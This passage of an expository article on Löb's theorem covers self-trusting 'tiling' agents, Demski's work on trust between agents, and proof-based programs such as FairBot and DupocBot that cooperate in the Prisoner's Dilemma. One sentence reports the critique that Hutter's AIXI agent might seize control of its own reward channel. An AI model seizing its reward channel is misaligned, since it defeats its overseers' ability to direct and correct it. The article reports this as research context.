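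No choice of P can restore this trust in full. Suppose that T is consistent and that P is a Σ1 formula satisfying the first condition, so that T proves P(φ) whenever it proves φ. By self-reference, there is a sentence D for which T proves D ↔ ¬P(D), so D is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. If T proved P(D) → D, it would also prove P(D) → ¬P(D), and therefore ¬P(D). It would then prove D, and by the first condition P(D), contradicting its consistency. This argument uses neither the second condition nor the third. So a consistent theory can't prove P(φ) → φ for every Π1 claim φ, even if it proves its own consistency in some sense.

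Another way to avoid the problem is to weaken the arithmetic. Dan Willard, a computer scientist, designed "self-verifying" systems that are consistent and prove their own consistency for a standard notion of proof. They express arithmetic through operations that never produce large numbers, such as subtraction and division, and treat addition and multiplication as relations between numbers. They prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, suitably translated, but lack the axiom that any two numbers have a product. The versions that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs also lack the axioms that any two numbers have a sum and that every number has a successor.

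This blocks line 4 of Löb's proof, □X → □□X. Suppose y codes a proof of X. Any proof of that fact has to mention y and check it symbol by symbol, so its code is a far larger number, and the system cannot in general prove that such a large number exists. The second condition may also fail, because joining two proofs gives a longer one whose code is roughly the product of theirs. Some of Willard's systems do guarantee that sums exist, but they prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a proof method without modus ponens.

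If an agent reasoning in such a system numbered the steps of a plan, it couldn't prove that every step has a next one. Even if the system could prove that any two numbers have a sum, the agent couldn't prove in general that a calculation needing n × n steps finishes for every n, though it could prove this for any particular n. It still couldn't fully trust its successor, because the argument about D applies here too. Willard's systems prove only an approximation to reflection, which restricts the size of the numbers in the conclusion.

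### Does the obstacle matter for real AI systems?

No one expected a real AI system to work like the agent in the 2013 paper. The post that announced it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, acknowledges that first-order logic represents most real environments poorly. It defends starting with such a simple model by analogy with chess, where someone who couldn't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would have no hope of designing a practical program. The post also gives a narrower reason for using proof, which is that small chances of catastrophe accumulate over many self-modifications. A thousand rewrites with an independent risk of 0.1% each would give a total risk of about 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step, and a program's changes to its own code happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

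Critics replied that capable agents will reason with probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares answer that diagonal arguments can return in another form. Christiano and colleagues had designed a probabilistic system partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. This is good evidence that giving up proofs doesn't make self-trust safe, though it doesn't show that every probabilistic agent faces an obstacle to approving its successors.

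In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. The commenter preferred to wait until the form of advanced AI was clearer, and meanwhile to help thoughtful people into positions of influence. The reply to such objections was that a definite model, even a wrong one, lets researchers state exactly what it can't do. The example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which had helped critics state its flaws formally, such as the possibility that the agent seizes control of its own reward channel. The objection now looks right about the particular model, since today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks that don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. The reply has some support too, because later work on tiling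 began from the problem that the 2013 paper defined.

Another commenter suggested avoiding self-modification by keeping the AI's methods of thinking and deciding fixed and letting only its beliefs change. Others answered that any agent that learns is in effect changing itself. A sophisticated agent should be able to predict that new evidence will improve its later decisions, and that prediction is already a form of trust in a successor.

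A program can also be open to change while the checker stays out of its reach. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model or a person may propose a change to a running interpreter. A small trusted checker accepts the change only with a proof that it preserves existing behavior. One accepted change multiplies a number in the function position by its arguments, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only with approval from the level above.

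Amin doesn't discuss Löb's theorem, but the design suggests why proof-checked self-modification can work in practice. Each proof covers one specific change, and people outside the system trust the checker, so the system never has to prove that everything its checker will accept is true. The obstacle would return if the system had to justify replacing the checker with another that used the same theory.

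### Tiling research in 2025 and 2026

The main recent work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), drops the requirement that an agent prove its actions will succeed. Its agents maximize expected utility, and one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI leaving people free to correct it.

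The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. For example, suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it pays you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, you should refuse once you see heads. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expected to refuse would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

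Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. One assumption is that forcing a later choice by self-modification is worth as much as making the same choice without it. The agent also knows that its later choice will maximize expected utility, even if it doesn't know what that choice will be. Forcing a choice therefore can't be better than leaving the decision to its later self.

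The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it relies on a strong assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent must expect its later choice to be as valuable as the best choice really is, without knowing which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations, which again raises problems of self-reference. Demski and colleagues hope to handle these with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

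A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. Self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most ε, and under suitable learning conditions the average error shrinks to zero. One version of the result requires certain probabilities to be independent, while another instead requires the agent to keep exploring its environment. The difficulty again comes from limited computation rather than Löb's theorem.

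Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper put self-modifying actions in a separate class with certain effects, whereas the second gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Coherent Care*, an essay written in preparation for the next theorem, Demski defends updateless decision theory but acknowledges that someone has to supply the agent's initial probabilities. This seems a serious drawback when an agent's basic concepts can change as it learns, a case that Demski considers important for trust between people and AI systems.

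## From 2014: programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its own copy by the direct route, but it also lets some programs cooperate with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so classical game theory predicts that players who meet only once will both defect, even though each would get more if both cooperated.

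The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit the program by defecting while it cooperates. But it also defects against a program that does the same thing in another programming language. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't easily fix this, because two programs that try it will simulate each other forever.

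### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. This idealized FairBot considers proofs of every length, so no computer could run it.

If an opponent's run against FairBot halts with the output "cooperate", the statement that it does so is a true Σ1 sentence. By plain Σ1-completeness, PA proves this sentence, so FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent does too. Since PA's theorems are true, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

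Two FairBots are a harder case. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If both cooperate, A and B are true Σ1 sentences, so PA proves them, as it should. If both defect, A and B are false and PA proves neither, which is equally coherent. Löb's theorem rules out the second possibility. PA proves each of the following:

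1. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by the first and second conditions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by the definition of FairBot.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. When the two programs are identical, A and B are the same sentence, which is a Henkin sentence because A ↔ □A. Löb's answer to Henkin's question therefore also proves that FairBot cooperates with itself.

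Line 4 depends on the third condition because it uses Löb's theorem. Since A is equivalent to □B, the condition □B → □□B gives A → □A. So PA proves that if the first FairBot cooperates, there is a proof that it does, which is what the second FairBot searches for. Plain Σ1-completeness isn't enough here, because the argument can't assume that the search succeeds.

The two FairBots can use different theories, as long as both include PA. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). These theories contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate.

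The second program, however, is no longer safe. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, but the false axiom implies that it will cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates and loses. FairBot's safety depends on its theory proving no false Σ1 sentences.

### PrudentBot and the proof of defection

FairBot defects against a program that always defects, but PA can't prove that it does. FairBot defects exactly when PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates, which is a Π1 condition. PA proves that this opponent defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. FairBot's defection is therefore equivalent in PA to Con(PA), which PA does not prove but PA+1 does.

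This matters for a program designed to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and compare the constant cooperator to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something much worse but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting friends. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates exactly when both of these hold:

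- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a constant defector.

The constant cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves what the test requires. That leaves only the first test, which gives the same pair of equivalences as for two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PrudentBot also passes its own second test and cooperates with itself. If the second test used PA instead of PA+1, both FairBot and PrudentBot would fail it, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

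An agent that acts only on what PA proves about its opponents' choices needs some test involving a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against a constant cooperator. Suppose such an agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from a constant cooperator, so it must cooperate with both.

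### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents a lemma by James Payor that gives another route to cooperation. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof has five lines:

1. x → (□x → x), by logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first and second conditions.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by the first condition.
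5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof doesn't use the third condition, and it needs no specially constructed sentence like X in Löb's proof.

To apply the lemma to a group, let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each agent cooperate exactly when PA proves □E → E. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets □E → E as trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will, so each agent cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy. Since every agent applies the same test, PA proves E ↔ □(□E → E), and the lemma gives E. Critch estimates that this takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that proves Löb's theorem first.

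For ordinary provability, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because the formalized theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. The lemma could be more useful for other kinds of belief. Demski points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that the equivalence fails for probabilities, since you can think your opinion of x is very probably accurate while thinking x itself is unlikely. Demski expected the lemma to extend to probabilistic reasoning more easily than Löb's theorem, but had not found a general decision procedure based on it.

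Giving up the third condition has a drawback. With ordinary provability, the group agents are safe because if one of them cooperates, PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves E, and everyone cooperates.

If we replace □ with a Rosser formula that satisfies only the first two conditions, Payor's lemma still applies, so the agents still cooperate with each other. But if one member of the group always defects, PA refutes E. PA also proves that E isn't provable in Rosser's sense, since otherwise 0 = 1 would be provable in that sense too. PA therefore trivially proves "If E is provable, then E". As a result, the other agents cooperate with the defector, so the first two conditions aren't enough for safety.

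A commenter on Critch's post raised a similar worry, that an agent that could prove that no proof of E exists would cooperate anyway. The reply was that Löb's theorem makes such a proof impossible. This holds when proofs can be of any length, but PA can often prove that a sentence has no proof of at most a given length. A version with limited searches therefore needs carefully chosen limits.

### Programs that stop searching

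DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, so that its search always ends. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study it together with its mirror image, CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The limit matters even against an opponent that always defects. A billion symbols are more than enough to prove that such an opponent defects, but ten are too few.

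DupocBot(k) and its copy cooperate with each other when k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit within k symbols. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and about 95% guessed that both would defect.

The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch introduced in a 2016 preprint and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Let □_k φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a sentence that mentions the number k. The form needed here is that if PA proves that □_k φ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number, then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

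Let φ[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the assumption holds. The theorem then implies that the two copies cooperate for all sufficiently large k. The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two copies of CupodBot(k) defect, although CupodBot seems more generous.

### The bounded third condition

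Limiting the length of proofs turns the third condition into a claim about cost. It becomes

□_ℓ φ → □_{P(ℓ)} □_ℓ φ.

If φ has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then the system can prove that fact in at most P(ℓ) symbols. The function P measures how much longer this verification can be than the original proof.

The proof of the bounded theorem must keep this length below k. It uses a limit g much smaller than k and a self-referential sentence X equivalent to □_g X → φ[k].

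Suppose first that X has a proof of at most g symbols. By the bounded third condition, there is then a proof of at most P(g) symbols that X has such a proof. Combining the two proofs gives one of φ[k] whose length is roughly g + P(g), plus a little for the connecting steps. If the total is below k, then □_k φ[k] holds, and so does φ[k].

This reasoning shows that □_g X implies φ[k], which proves X. The reasoning is the same for every k except for the number k itself, which takes about log k symbols to write in binary. The proof of X is therefore no longer than some fixed power of log k. If g is at least that large, X has a proof of at most g symbols, and φ[k] follows.

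So g must be large enough for the proof of X but small enough that P(g) stays below k. Critch and colleagues assumed that P is linear, because checking a proof in a realistic system takes time proportional to its length. A polynomial P also works. If g is a power of log k, then P(g) is at most about a larger power of log k, and k eventually exceeds every such power. Exponential growth could break the argument, since 2 to the power (log k)² grows faster than k.

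Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced the assumption with a theorem. They worked in PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one is 0 and the other is 1. There they proved the bounded third condition with a polynomial P of degree 16, and checked the proof in Lean. They built on Foundation, the library that already contained ordinary provable Σ1-completeness.

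The proof of the bounded condition takes up 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. Until it was finished, the Lean proofs of the bounded Löb theorem and of DupocBot's cooperation with itself had to assume the condition. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every step, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the agents.

The project also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues. They had described an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But a proof that the agent defects shows that the "if" part is false, which makes the whole implication true. A short enough proof that the agent defects therefore makes it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem it defects against every opponent when its limit on proof length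 is large enough.

### Proving that a search fails

The 2022 paper left open the outcome of DupocBot(k) against CupodBot(k). Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem for their system without Löb's theorem. Swapping the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot's search into CupodBot's, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

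If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible because the system's theorems are true. So both fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k, not only for large ones.

Proving that another program's search fails is harder than proving that it succeeds. For example, a program could cooperate with its copy if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and defect otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the proved sentence false, so the search must fail and the program defects. "This program defects" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols. When a search succeeds, others can check the proof it found with a known amount of work, but proving that a search failed can require a higher limit on proof length than the search itself used.

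PrudentBot faces the same difficulty. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to proofs of limited length, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues define a version of PrudentBot that runs both of its searches in the same theory and limits them to proofs of at most k symbols. As intended, it defects against a program that always cooperates, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself depends on whether k symbols are enough to prove that certain searches fail.

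Showing that they do would settle an open question about consistency. For each number n, the system proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, because this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. PrudentBot could use the stronger theory PA+1 when searches are unlimited, but when they are limited, the natural substitute is a higher limit for the second search.

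### How large must the limit be?

The bounded Löb theorem shows that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every sufficiently large k, but Duclaux and colleagues do not compute how large k must be. A degree of 16 suggests that their argument would give an enormous number. For illustration, if the proof to be verified had only log₂ k symbols, and verifying it took exactly the 16th power of that length, k would have to be more than 3 × 10³² for the verification to fit within k, apart from a few tiny values. The shortest proof of cooperation may be far shorter than the one this method produces.

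A search can be short even when the limit is large. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but if both programs try a known proof of cooperation first, they can stop as soon as they have checked it.

The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026) lists the size of the limit as an open problem. The general problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. Levine would like a polynomial bound with explicit constants, which would show how much proof search is enough for cooperation, not just that cooperation is possible. For FairBot with a search limit, the problem is to prove that the growth condition in Critch's theorem holds in a specific system, and then find an explicit limit above which two copies cooperate.

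The November 2026 result seems to cover the first of these steps, since it fixes a system and proves the bounded Löb theorem for it without further assumptions, but it doesn't give the explicit limit. The general problem also remains open, although a polynomial answer is plausible because the work of verifying proofs grows polynomially. Levine suggests starting with an experiment that runs a limited proof search in a weak theory for two specific programs and records the smallest k at which they cooperate.
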